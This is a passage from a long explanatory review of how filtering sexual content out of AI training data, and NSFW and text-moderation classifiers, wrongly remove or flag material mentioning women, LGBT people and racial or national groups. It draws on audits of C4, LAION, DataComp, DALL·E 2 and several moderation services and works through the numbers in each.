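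The blocklist also removed pages at different rates depending on their variety of English. Based on labels from a model trained on tweets, it removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The filter probably removed many pages that people wrote about their own lives and communities, which are some of the best examples of non-pornographic uses of "Black" and "Latina".

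### Why removing pornography may not restore the balance

Suppose a filter removes a share *a* of the pornographic pages that contain an identity term and a share *b* of the ordinary ones. The odds that a remaining page with the term is pornographic are then:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Filtering lowers the odds that a page containing an identity term is pornographic only if it removes a larger share of the pornographic pages with that term than of the other pages with it. A filter triggered by the identity term itself removes both kinds of page at the same rate, so it does not change the odds.

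In the first section's hypothetical web, the identity term appeared on 1,000 pornographic pages and 95 ordinary ones. Each of the three filters in the table removes 90% of all pornographic pages and 2% of all ordinary pages. They differ only in how they treat ordinary pages with the term.

| Ordinary pages with the term that the filter removes | Pages left with the term (pornographic / ordinary) | Pornographic share | How many times likelier the term is on a pornographic page |
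|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 / 95 | 91% | 200 |
| 2% | 100 / 93 | 52% | 200 |
| 60% | 100 / 38 | 72% | 490 |
| 90% | 100 / 9.5 | 91% | 1,960 |

The third column shows the proportions in which the term appears in the training data of a generator or language model that learns from the whole filtered collection, so even the filter in the third row helps such a model. The last column matters for safety classifiers, which builders often train on equal numbers of sexual and ordinary examples. Balancing the examples this way cancels the fall in the total amount of pornography and leaves only the ratio in the last column.

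A careful filter doesn't affect such a classifier, but a crude one makes the term a stronger signal of pornography. With a ratio of 200, the classifier gave the neutral phrase about cooking dinner a 91% probability of being sexual. With a ratio of 490, it would give 96%. The same thing happens if the builder takes only the ordinary examples from the filtered collection and gets the pornographic ones elsewhere, because the crude filter leaves too few ordinary examples that contain the term.

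Filtering probably lowered the sexual share of C4 pages containing "gay" or "lesbian". The remaining pages contain none of the words on its blocklist, and most of the removed "gay" and "lesbian" pages in the sample were sexual or offensive. It is less clear whether the two terms became stronger signals of sexual content, because nobody has reported how many harmless pages with each term survived. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist applied, so someone could count those pages without training a model.

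### Newer audits of text filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the C4 word list and six other filters to newer Common Crawl pages. They looked up the people named on the pages in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

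The word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women, 3% of those of post-colonial women, 2.3% of those of Western men and 1.6% of those of post-colonial men. Western people lost a larger share of their mentions than post-colonial people, but the gap between women and men was wider. Some of these removals were presumably intended, since the Western women whom the word-list and classifier filters removed most often were pornographic actors. Some mentions of men may have been removed by mistake, because "dick", one of the five most frequent matches, is also a man's first name.

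The study covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, so it can't show what happens to a phrase like "an Asian woman", which doesn't name a specific person.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), searched Common Crawl for sentences with words for gender and nationality and ran four filters on them. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

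Every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so these percentages show which filter flagged a sentence, not how often the filters flag sentences about a group. To support its conclusion that the filters over-flag marginalised groups, the paper needs a comparison that starts from all the acceptable sentences about each group.

When a sentence naming an East Asian nationality triggered a filter, the sexual word list was among the filters responsible 82% of the time. The figure was 46% for Western Europe and 99% for Central America. These differences fit the idea that web text mentions some nationalities in sexual contexts more often than others. South Asia's figure of 43%, however, does not fit what the "Desi" captions in LAION-400M suggested. Some regions have few sentences, and Central America's 99% could come from a handful of repetitive websites.

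Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure doesn't estimate the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed and asked the students to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it.

The filters also missed sexual material that names a place. None of the four flagged an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, because it used polite words. So a word list can remove an article about gay marriage but keep an escort agency's advert.

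Filtering by website can remove many pornographic pages while keeping nearly all other pages that use the same identity terms. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), *FineWeb*, a large open text collection, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 leave out pages from blacklisted addresses. A blacklist of pornographic sites removes their pages but keeps, for example, a newspaper article that uses the same terms. It misses sexual text on ordinary sites, and it also removes any harmless pages on blacklisted sites.

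Other developers filter with classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model project, removed the 5% of documents in each of nine languages that its classifiers scored as most toxic. The classifiers were trained on data covering violence and bias about race, gender and sexuality. Because the percentage is fixed, the filter would remove more documents that merely discuss these subjects when the collection is clean. Those extra removals could include documents that use identity terms, though this is untested.

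It is hard to check how the largest companies filter their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found little information about filtering in the recent ones. They list Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models with no reported method for removing harmful text from the training data.

### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

While preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI tested the effect of filtering on an earlier image generator, GLIDE. It trained two copies with identical settings, one on the full data and one on data without the images that its filters for sexual and violent content had flagged. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it, but it also generated fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men.

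Filtering also reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total, which hardly seems enough to explain the change for "a ceo". The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated the difference.

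OpenAI suggested two reasons for the loss. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. Or the filter may have wrongly flagged ordinary pictures of women. The word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody compared the removed pictures of women and men by hand.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a given image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers of both. It then gave each remaining image *x* a weight:

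$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, images of that kind are four times as common there as in the filtered data, so the image gets a weight of 4. During training, this has the same effect as showing the generator the image four times. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of picture and not just copy the filter's decisions.

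With these weights, "man" and "woman" came within 1% of their original frequency, and the generator behaved much more like the unfiltered copy on the prompts that had exposed the problem. This is the most promising remedy of the three cases because it removes the sexual pictures and gives the remaining ones more weight. For an identity term, that would give more weight to ordinary uses without bringing back the pornographic ones.

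Reweighting needs ordinary pictures to work with. If a filter removes nearly every picture of some group, reweighting shows the generator the few that remain repeatedly. OpenAI found in the same project that generators tend to memorise images that appear many times, so very large weights might cause copying. OpenAI published no counts for "Asian", "Latina" or any other racial term, and did not report whether neutral prompts with such terms led to fewer sexual pictures.

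For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, partly to avoid removing so many pictures of women. An early version of the model produced suggestive pictures of people at a picnic. This may have been one result of the change, but OpenAI doesn't connect the two.

### What CLIP removed from DataComp

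The CLIP filter that shaped LAION's collections selected images by how well they matched their captions, not by whether they contained sexual material. DataComp, a later research project on how to choose training data, used the same method on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that had already been through an NSFW filter. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated the CLIP step on a sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs and kept the best-matching 30%.

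Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" failed CLIP filtering more often than captions with other identity terms. C4's blocklist had also removed these kinds of words most often, although CLIP has no list of forbidden words. The reason is unclear. These captions may come from sites that describe their pictures poorly, or CLIP may represent such pictures poorly.

An automatic face analyser found 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before the CLIP step and 63.9% more afterwards. A difference of only 3.8 percentage points in the pass rates widened the gap this much.

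Captions containing "Asian", "Latina", "Latino" or "Latinx" passed the filter more often alongside a word for women than alongside a word for men, while "European" showed the opposite pattern. Hong and colleagues link this to the sexualisation of Asian and Latina women. A more mundane explanation also fits. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, and their captions tend to be literal descriptions. If many of the extra captions were like "Asian woman drinking coffee", the filter was adding neutral identity descriptions, which would weaken a sexual association. Reading a few hundred of the captions would show which explanation is right.

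The study also partly answers whether selecting with CLIP raises or lowers the share of pornography, a question LAION's papers left open. Among about 400,000 pairs from websites of known type, the researchers found 211 with sexually explicit captions that the NSFW filter had missed. Only 11 of these (5%) passed the CLIP step, compared with 30% of all pairs, so their share fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

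This is less reassuring about pictures than about captions. The researchers read only English captions from sites that an internet company had classed as NSFW, and did not look at the images. Of all the pairs from those sites, regardless of caption, 25% passed. For the full collection, Hong and colleagues estimate that about 33 million pairs from NSFW sites, a category that also includes violence and extremism, survive both filters. A pornographic picture with a mild caption, such as a nationality and the word "woman", would be among the pairs most likely to pass, and it would teach a model to associate women of that nationality with pornography.

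### The case for leaving it in

Díaz and colleagues estimated that removing sexual content from LAION-400M could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. For text, they suggest keeping the sexual material and tagging it instead, so that a model can learn to recognise it without producing it by default. Tagging also lets the model distinguish pornographic uses of a word like "Latina" from ordinary ones, provided that the ordinary uses are not over-flagged.

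Filtering unwanted text out of training data also seems to make models worse at recognising it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on differently filtered text, then trained every copy further on the same labelled examples of toxic language. Copies whose original training data contained a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at detecting it. For this task, the researchers recommend filtering out the *least* toxic documents, the reverse of normal practice.

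Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar but modest effect with C4. They removed text a toxicity classifier scored above a strict threshold and trained a language model on the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a detector built on the filtered model scored 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. The filtered model also became worse at predicting ordinary text about people, and the loss was larger for actresses than for actors. Among ethnic groups, it was largest for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best. This is direct evidence that filtering training data can remove some of a model's knowledge of a group's ordinary life.

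*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) adds that a model trained on some text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, was easier to steer away from toxic language afterwards. All three studies are about toxicity, which mostly concerns insults, threats and hate. Toxicity overlaps with pornography, but a pornographic title can be friendly in tone.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have trained the same safety classifier with and without pornographic text and compared its errors on neutral identity descriptions. Longpre and colleagues came close by comparing copies of a model that differed only in their pretraining text. But they filtered that text for toxicity, and they reported overall accuracy, not which harmless sentences each copy misclassified. OpenAI trained two generators on data that differed in sexual content, but neither was a classifier, and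 the published word counts concern gender.

The missing experiment would be feasible at the scale of the 2023 study. A team could remove pornographic pages by website, train one model on the full text and one on the rest, and give both the same labelled examples of sexual and ordinary writing. It would then set the thresholds so that both classifiers catch the same share of real pornography. Otherwise, a classifier that flagged less of everything would look fairer. If the model trained without the pornographic pages flagged "an interracial couple cooking dinner" less often than the other model did, and the difference was smaller for "a married couple cooking dinner", those pages would be the likely cause of the extra flags.

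A null result would be harder to interpret, because the labelled examples might contain the same association. The team could check for this by repeating the comparison after adding neutral identity descriptions to the labelled data. They should also vary the number of neutral descriptions separately from the amount of pornography, since the worked example suggests that too few ordinary uses can do as much harm as too many sexual ones.

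## Image classifiers and photographs of ordinary people

OpenAI could not tell whether the filter for DALL·E 2's training data removed so many pictures of women because the pictures were sexual or because the filter was wrong. Testing a classifier on photographs known to be harmless avoids this problem, since every flag is an error. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) did this with three classifiers that researchers use to clean datasets or check generated images. It compared errors by gender, skin tone and age, but not by ethnicity, so it tests the suspicion about racialized sexual categories only indirectly.

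### The three classifiers

One of them is a convolutional neural network, a model that finds small patterns in an image, such as edges and textures, and combines them into larger ones. Its developer collected the training images with scripts by Alexander Kim, a data scientist in Montreal. Kim's own collection had over 220,000 images in five categories: pornography, pornographic drawings, harmless drawings, neutral pictures and "sexy" ones, which included bikinis and beach volleyball (Synced, 2019). In the instructions for the scripts, *NSFW Data Scraper*, Kim calls the categories loosely defined and warns that the dataset is noisy. The network's page, PyPI's *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, lists its accuracy as 93%, a single average that could hide large differences between groups. Leu and colleagues counted an image as flagged only if its pornography score was above 0.7, so a beach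 photo that the network rated only "sexy" passed.

LAION's classifier tagged 3% of LAION-5B as NSFW. It is a small network on top of CLIP, trained on about 242,000 LAION-5B images. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the audit again used 0.7 as the threshold. Other developers can use it to filter their own data, and NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw* documents a version for that purpose.

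Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares CLIP's vector for an image with 17 stored sexual concepts, so it needs no training of its own. Rando and colleagues also found three "special care" concepts in its code. If an image is close to one of these, the checker lowers its thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts, which makes it more likely to block the image. *UnsafeBench* (2024) included the checker among five common image safety classifiers.

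Racial labels on pornographic sites could affect these systems to different degrees. The convolutional network learned from pictures sorted into categories, so a word like "Latina" in a title could influence it only by changing which pictures the scripts collected. The other two systems rely on CLIP, which learned from captions. The safety checker should be the most susceptible to these labels, since its stored concepts are vectors made from words.

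### Photographs that should all pass

The audit used photographs of people from two datasets. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains about three million web images with alt text, and its makers had filtered out pornography. MSCOCO contains images of everyday scenes with the objects labelled by hand.

In two earlier studies, crowd workers had labelled the perceived gender and skin tone of people in some of these images. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) covers GCC and also includes labels for age and ethnicity. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) covers MSCOCO. Both used a six-point scale of skin colour, with the first three points counted as lighter and the rest as darker. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same label, which left over 11,000 from each set for the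 gender comparison. As a control, they used 11,685 images from PASS, which contains no people.

The table gives the false positive rates.

| Photographs | Convolutional network | LAION's classifier | Safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0.09% | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| GCC, women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| GCC, men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| GCC, lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| GCC, darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
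| MSCOCO, women | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| MSCOCO, men | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| MSCOCO, lighter skin | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| MSCOCO, darker skin | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

(The paper prints 0.397% for the convolutional network on images without people, but it also reports 10 errors in 11,685 images, which is 0.09%.)

### Women and men

On GCC, LAION's classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. Most women in the wrongly flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. The classifier flagged few men, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

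The 18.5% probably overstates the error. Leu and colleagues treated every GCC image as harmless, although they suspected that this loosely collected set contained more borderline pictures and described some of the flagged ones as having a more sexual tone. Women and men in GCC also differ in what they are doing. Garcia and colleagues' annotators marked 43% of the women as posing and 5% as doing sports, compared with 21% and 27% of the men. The MSCOCO figures are probably more reliable, and LAION's classifier still flagged women six times as often as men in that set. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, also found a gender bias when they tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes.

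Errors of this size would noticeably change a dataset. The GCC images in the gender comparison show men 1.75 times as often as women. If a developer removed every image LAION's classifier flagged, the ratio would rise to 2.14, even though none of those images was supposed to be sexual.

Wrong flags could also make up much of the 3% of LAION-5B that the classifier tagged. If a tenth of the collection's images showed only women (an invented share), wrongly flagged pictures of women would make up 0.5% of the collection at the MSCOCO error rate, or a sixth of everything tagged. At the GCC rate, they would make up nearly 1.9% of the collection, or about three fifths of everything tagged. The true figure also depends on the threshold LAION used for its tags.

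### Faces, food and age

Leu and colleagues made heatmaps of the flagged images to find out what triggered the errors. For the two systems based on CLIP, they repeatedly hid random parts of an image and recorded how the score changed. If hiding a region tended to lower the score, that region contributed to the flag.

With LAION's classifier, the heatmaps highlighted a face in almost every picture, usually a woman's. In one photograph of a woman beside a man who was wearing much less, the heatmap still highlighted her face. The researchers concluded that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. The classifier seems to have learned this association from its training data, since nobody writing rules for explicit content would list faces. Women's faces are common in pornography, and the training data apparently had too few harmless examples for the classifier to learn that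 a face alone means little. The heatmaps are only examples, however, and the researchers did not count how many errors faces caused.

Women's faces had less influence on the safety checker, which also flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. When it flagged someone eating, the heatmap usually highlighted the food. Some of its secret concepts probably describe body parts shaped like these foods. This may be why its gender gap is small on GCC and absent on MSCOCO. The convolutional network also flagged many people eating, but its heatmaps highlighted their mouths and faces. It often flagged hands too. The researchers could not explain this but suspected that exposed skin played a part.

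The age results, available only for GCC, differ between the classifiers. LAION's flagged 12.3% of images of people who looked 15 to 29, 3.5% of those of adults aged 30 to 64, 1.2% of those of children and none of the 223 images of older people. The safety checker flagged children most, at 9.1%, but also 5.8% of the older people. The convolutional network's rates were 1.1% for children, 0.9% for the 15 to 29 group, 0.4% for adults and zero for older people. (The paper's text attributes the safety checker's pattern to LAION's classifier and vice versa, so these figures follow its table.)

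Many of the wrongly flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes, which again suggests that exposed skin matters. Some of the 9.1% may also result from deliberate policy. If any of the safety checker's "special care" concepts describes children, the checker applies lower thresholds to their pictures.

### Lighter and darker skin

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people in both sets of photographs. The opposite would be expected if racial labels on pornographic sites made classifiers more likely to flag anyone who isn't White.

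Leu and colleagues advise caution because the lighter-skinned group was about eight times as large. That difference makes the smaller group's rate less precise but does not bias it. LAION's classifier flagged about 20 of the 1,048 GCC images of darker-skinned people. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be from about 1.2% to 2.9%, still far below 8.4%. The convolutional network's results are much less certain, since its GCC rate for darker-skinned people is based on a single flagged photograph.

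A difference in gender mix is a better explanation. If skin tone had no effect of its own, a group's expected false positive rate would be

$$F=w\,F_{\text{women}}+(1-w)\,F_{\text{men}}$$

where *w* is the share of women in the group. The audit does not report this share, but Garcia and colleagues' annotations allow an estimate. Women make up at most 38% of the people marked as White in GCC and 22% of those marked as Black. Using these shares for the lighter and darker groups, the formula gives LAION's classifier expected rates of 7.5% and 4.7%. The gender mix would therefore explain a gap of 2.8 percentage points, a little under half of the observed 6.4.

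It explains almost none of the safety checker's gap between skin-tone groups. The checker flagged women and men at much more similar rates, so the same calculation predicts a gap of only 0.2 points, compared with the observed 3.6.

The content of the photographs may account for some of the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that lighter-skinned people in MSCOCO appear more often indoors and with furniture, while darker-skinned people appear more often outdoors and with vehicles. Much pornography is filmed indoors, so a classifier trained on it could well be more likely to flag a photograph containing a sofa than one containing a bus. In GCC, lighter-skinned people also fill more of the picture on average, so their faces and skin are more prominent. Both differences are separate from how a classifier responds to skin colour itself.

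GCC contains far too few East Asian people for a sexual association with "Asian" to have raised the rate for the lighter-skinned group. That group can include East Asian as well as White people, but the annotators marked only 953 of the 35,347 people as East Asian, compared with 22,098 as White. East Asian people can make up only about 3% of the lighter-skinned group.

For the same reason, the comparison could easily miss a strong bias against East Asian women. If four in ten of the East Asian people were women, and LAION's classifier flagged them twice as often as other women, this would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the rate for lighter-skinned people. Latina women are even harder to identify in these figures because they may appear in either skin-tone group.

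The audit is therefore evidence against a general bias towards flagging darker-skinned people, but it doesn't show whether classifiers over-flag the particular groups that pornographic sites label. It also suggests another way pornography could cause over-flagging. Pornographic sites use racial labels for performers who differ from the majority, and most of the women in a classifier's explicit training images may well be White. If White women make up a smaller share of the harmless training images, the classifier could learn to associate White women with explicit content, regardless of the captions. Checking this would require the ethnic mix of both sets of training images, which none of these developers has published.

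The effect of ethnicity would be easy to test directly, because GCC already has the labels. The annotated images include 1,168 with a Latino person, 707 with an East Asian person and 616 with an Indian person. If a third of the East Asian images show women, a false positive rate near 18.5% would have a margin of error of about five points, precise enough to reveal a doubling of the rate but not a small difference. Garcia and colleagues compared ethnic groups when they tested the safety checker on generated pictures, but the checker flagged only 36, too few to learn much about any group except White people.

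### Commercial "raciness" scores

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell other businesses image classifiers, some of which score how sexually suggestive, or "racy", a picture is. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through the three companies' services. Microsoft's scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and one of two men in underwear 14%. It was also 90% confident that a photograph of a pregnant belly was sexually suggestive. All three services misjudged a US National Cancer Institute photograph showing how to carry out a breast examination, which Amazon's labelled explicit nudity.

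These are individual examples, and the article gives no error rates. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. However, one test changed only the clothing. Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's score stayed below 22%. It rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when someone held the bra next to him. LAION's classifier seems to react to a face and Microsoft's to a garment, but both reactions mostly affect women.

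Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the labels were biased because straight men had probably labelled the training photographs. She thought they might see a photograph of a man exercising as being about fitness, but a similar one of a woman as racy. This is plausible, but a classifier could also learn to react to bras from accurate labels, if bras appear much more often in sexual training images than in harmless ones. The labels are private, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

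The Guardian also suspected that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, used such scores to limit how many people saw a post. Mauro's post with the women in underwear got eight views in an hour, compared with 655 for the one with the men. There was only one post of each kind, so something else may have caused the difference.

In an October 2026 test on generated images, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found significant limitations in current moderation systems, but human annotators agreed with 98.2% of the sexual-content flags from OpenAI's service. This measure, called precision, ignores the sexual images that a service misses, and it can be high even when a classifier wrongly flags many harmless images of one group. For example, a test might have 500 sexual images and 500 harmless ones, with 50 of the harmless images showing women from one group. A classifier that correctly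 flags 490 sexual images and wrongly flags 9 harmless ones has a precision of 98.2%. If all 9 show women from that group, its false positive rate for them is 18%, about the same as LAION's classifier has for women in GCC.

### Results by nationality

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report false positives on real photographs by ethnic group. Doh and colleagues used the same convolutional network in January 2026, but they ran it on generated pictures. Without human labels for those pictures, a higher flagging rate for one group could come from the generator rather than the detector.

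Journalists at the German broadcaster DW searched Google Images for women of different nationalities and ran the results through Google's own classifier (*'Racy' women on Google image search*, 2021). The classifier rated more than 40% of the pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 5% for German women and 4% for American women.

Most of this difference probably comes from the pictures themselves. When DW searched for "Brazilian women" in Portuguese, the share of pictures rated racy fell from 41% to 9%. If the classifier were reacting only to how Brazilian women look, the two shares would have been much closer. DW's staff also checked every picture rated racy and judged the ratings good enough to use, but did not report an error rate.

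The English results often came from dating sites and agencies that advertise foreign brides to Western men. For "Ukrainian women", 61 of the first 100 pictures linked to pages that objectified women, compared with 16 for "German women". A model trained on these sites could learn to associate a nationality with suggestive pictures even if its developers had removed all pornography from the training data.

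## Text moderation services and identity terms

Text filters are easier to test than image filters, because a tester can change one word of a sentence and keep the rest. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, tested its own classifier for rude comments this way. The classifier learned from arguments between Wikipedia editors, not from pornography, but the case shows each step by which training text leads to wrong flags.

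### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not. "Toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. A classifier trained on these labels gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

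The training comments explain why. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

$$\frac{0.096\times 0.03}{0.005}\approx 58\%$$

The same calculation gives 48% for "queer" and 38% for "homosexual", but only about 12% for "white" and 11% for "black".

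These counts can't explain every error. "Bisexual" appeared in 0.01% of toxic comments, or roughly one comment, and in a larger share of the rest. Yet it comes second, after "queer", in the paper's chart of false positive rates, which seems to list the terms from highest to lowest. The model probably treated it like "gay" and "homosexual" because the three words appear in similar sentences. A learned association would be expected to spread to related words in this way.

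"Asian" and "Japanese" are near the other end of the chart, and "Latina" is closer to the middle. All three words are common on pornographic sites, but Wikipedia editors apparently seldom used them as insults. A term's error rate therefore depends on the text a classifier learned from, and a filter trained on pornography could rank the same words quite differently.

Dixon and colleagues measured the errors using template sentences with a gap for an identity term. Some templates were harmless, such as one in which the speaker names their identity and invites questions, and others were abusive. Filling the gaps from a list of 51 terms gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences for any two terms were otherwise identical, so any difference in their false positive rates must come from the terms themselves.

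### Adding harmless examples

To fix this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. For each term, they added enough to bring its toxic share down to the average for all comments. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short, which made the model especially likely to rate a short harmless sentence containing "gay" as toxic. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to check whether any improvement came just from having more text.

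They summarised the bias by adding up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

$$D=\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|$$

The gaps for the 51 terms totaled 74.13 for the original classifier, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the repaired one. Each gap is at most 1, so a single model's total can't exceed 51, and these totals presumably cover all ten copies that the team trained of each version. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The repaired classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones as well as the original did.

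Apple's engineers had corrected their web filter's mistake about dolls in much the same way, by adding pages about toys. The Jigsaw experiment is better evidence because its control showed that adding random text did not reduce the bias. But two thirds of the bias remained after Jigsaw's repair.

The remedy can also require a lot of text. By the estimate above, about 370 of some 640 comments with "gay" were toxic, so lowering that share to the average would take around 3,200 more harmless examples for that word alone. In the first section's invented web, 1,000 of the 1,095 pages with the identity term were pornographic. Lowering that share to the web's average of 5% would take about 18,900 more ordinary pages. A builder could look for them elsewhere, as Dixon and colleagues did, but there may not be enough ordinary text about some groups in the language the filter covers.

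Another approach is to change a hateful sentence as little as possible to make it harmless, then train the classifier on both versions. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) identifies more false positives for identity words as a possible side effect to test for. If the editor makes a sexist sentence harmless by deleting "women", the classifier may learn that this word made the sentence sexist. Replacing the insult and keeping "women" would teach it that the word was not the problem.

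### OpenAI's attempt at the same repair

OpenAI's 69,000 artificial sentences are based on the same idea as Jigsaw's added passages. Markov and colleagues report that testers had found that text containing words such as "black" received high scores for hate and violence. The model should have flagged a sentence about hating Black people but not one about hating black cats. After the fix, "gay" could still raise a text's hate score.

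Deliberate policy can't explain these errors, because OpenAI's labelling rules allow neutral statements about group identity, as well as sex education and medical text.

Biased labels are harder to rule out. To find labeling mistakes, the team regularly split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Where a score disagreed with the label, the label might be wrong. This method finds careless mistakes, but it would miss a prejudice that most of the annotators shared, since both models would learn it.

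Another of OpenAI's checks has a similar weakness. To find the few words the model relied on, the researchers deleted words from training examples until the model's score fell below 0.8. They concluded that about 97% of these few words were truly unsafe, partly by checking them against other companies' filters. If those filters also over-flagged "gay", the comparison would have counted the word as a correct detection.

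The templates that Markov and colleagues describe produce insults, so they could do little to correct associations between identity terms and sexual content. On the paper's accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, the artificial sentences raised the score for sexual content only from 0.698 to 0.726. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real use then raised it to 0.943. This large improvement doesn't show whether the model gave lower sexual scores to neutral identity descriptions. A similar fix for sexual associations would need templates that put identity terms into both sexual and ordinary scenes.

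### An audit of five services

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, present what they call the first comprehensive audit of this kind of bias in moderation services. The final version appeared in November 2025. The audit covers Jigsaw's Perspective, Google's general moderation service, OpenAI's moderation service, and two language models that classify text according to written instructions, Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude. The paper's first version, by Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), lists the models as Llama Guard 2 and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results describe systems that are now more than two years old.

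The researchers sent each service 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 generally longer ones. Most of the comments come from a collection introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), for which people had marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 real comments. The longer texts are plot summaries of films and television episodes, along with OpenAI's test examples. For the summaries, the researchers used age ratings instead of labels. If a film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, any flag on its plot summary counted as an error.

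The audit sorts texts into nine groups: women, men, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. It defines speech suppression for a group *i* as the group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate:

$$S_i=\frac{\text{FPR}_i}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a service wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless texts, or 5%. If 400 of the 10,000 mention Latina women and the service flags 60 of those, the rate for that group is 15% and its speech suppression is 3 (15% divided by 5%). A value of 1 would mean that the service wrongly flags texts mentioning the group at the overall rate.

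Perspective and Google's service return only scores. For these, the researchers took each harmless text's highest score and divided the group's median by the overall median. Even a high ratio may not affect anyone, because a median can triple from 0.01 to 0.03 and still be far below a flagging threshold. OpenAI's service returns both scores and flags.

The table gives the worst ratio for each service and the group that received it.

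| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | 1.20, non-Christian | 3.58, non-Christian |
| Perspective (scores) | 1.58, LGBT | 1.22, men |
| OpenAI (scores) | 3.26, non-Christian | 1.88, women |
| OpenAI (flags) | 2.19, non-Christian | 5.05, men |
| Llama Guard (flags) | 2.33, white | 2.35, non-Christian |
| Claude (flags) | 1.97, white | 2.96, men |

The highest ratio does not correspond to the largest share of flagged texts, because OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless short texts but only 3% of longer ones. Its ratio of 2.19 for short non-Christian comments therefore means that it flagged about 44% of them, while its ratio of 5.05 for men in the longer texts means about 16%.

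Some ratios also reflect how the researchers chose the texts. They counted a film as about men if it appeared in Wikipedia categories such as films about kings, princes or brothers. Plots about kings tend to include wars and murders, which could trigger a violence filter whatever the sex of the characters.

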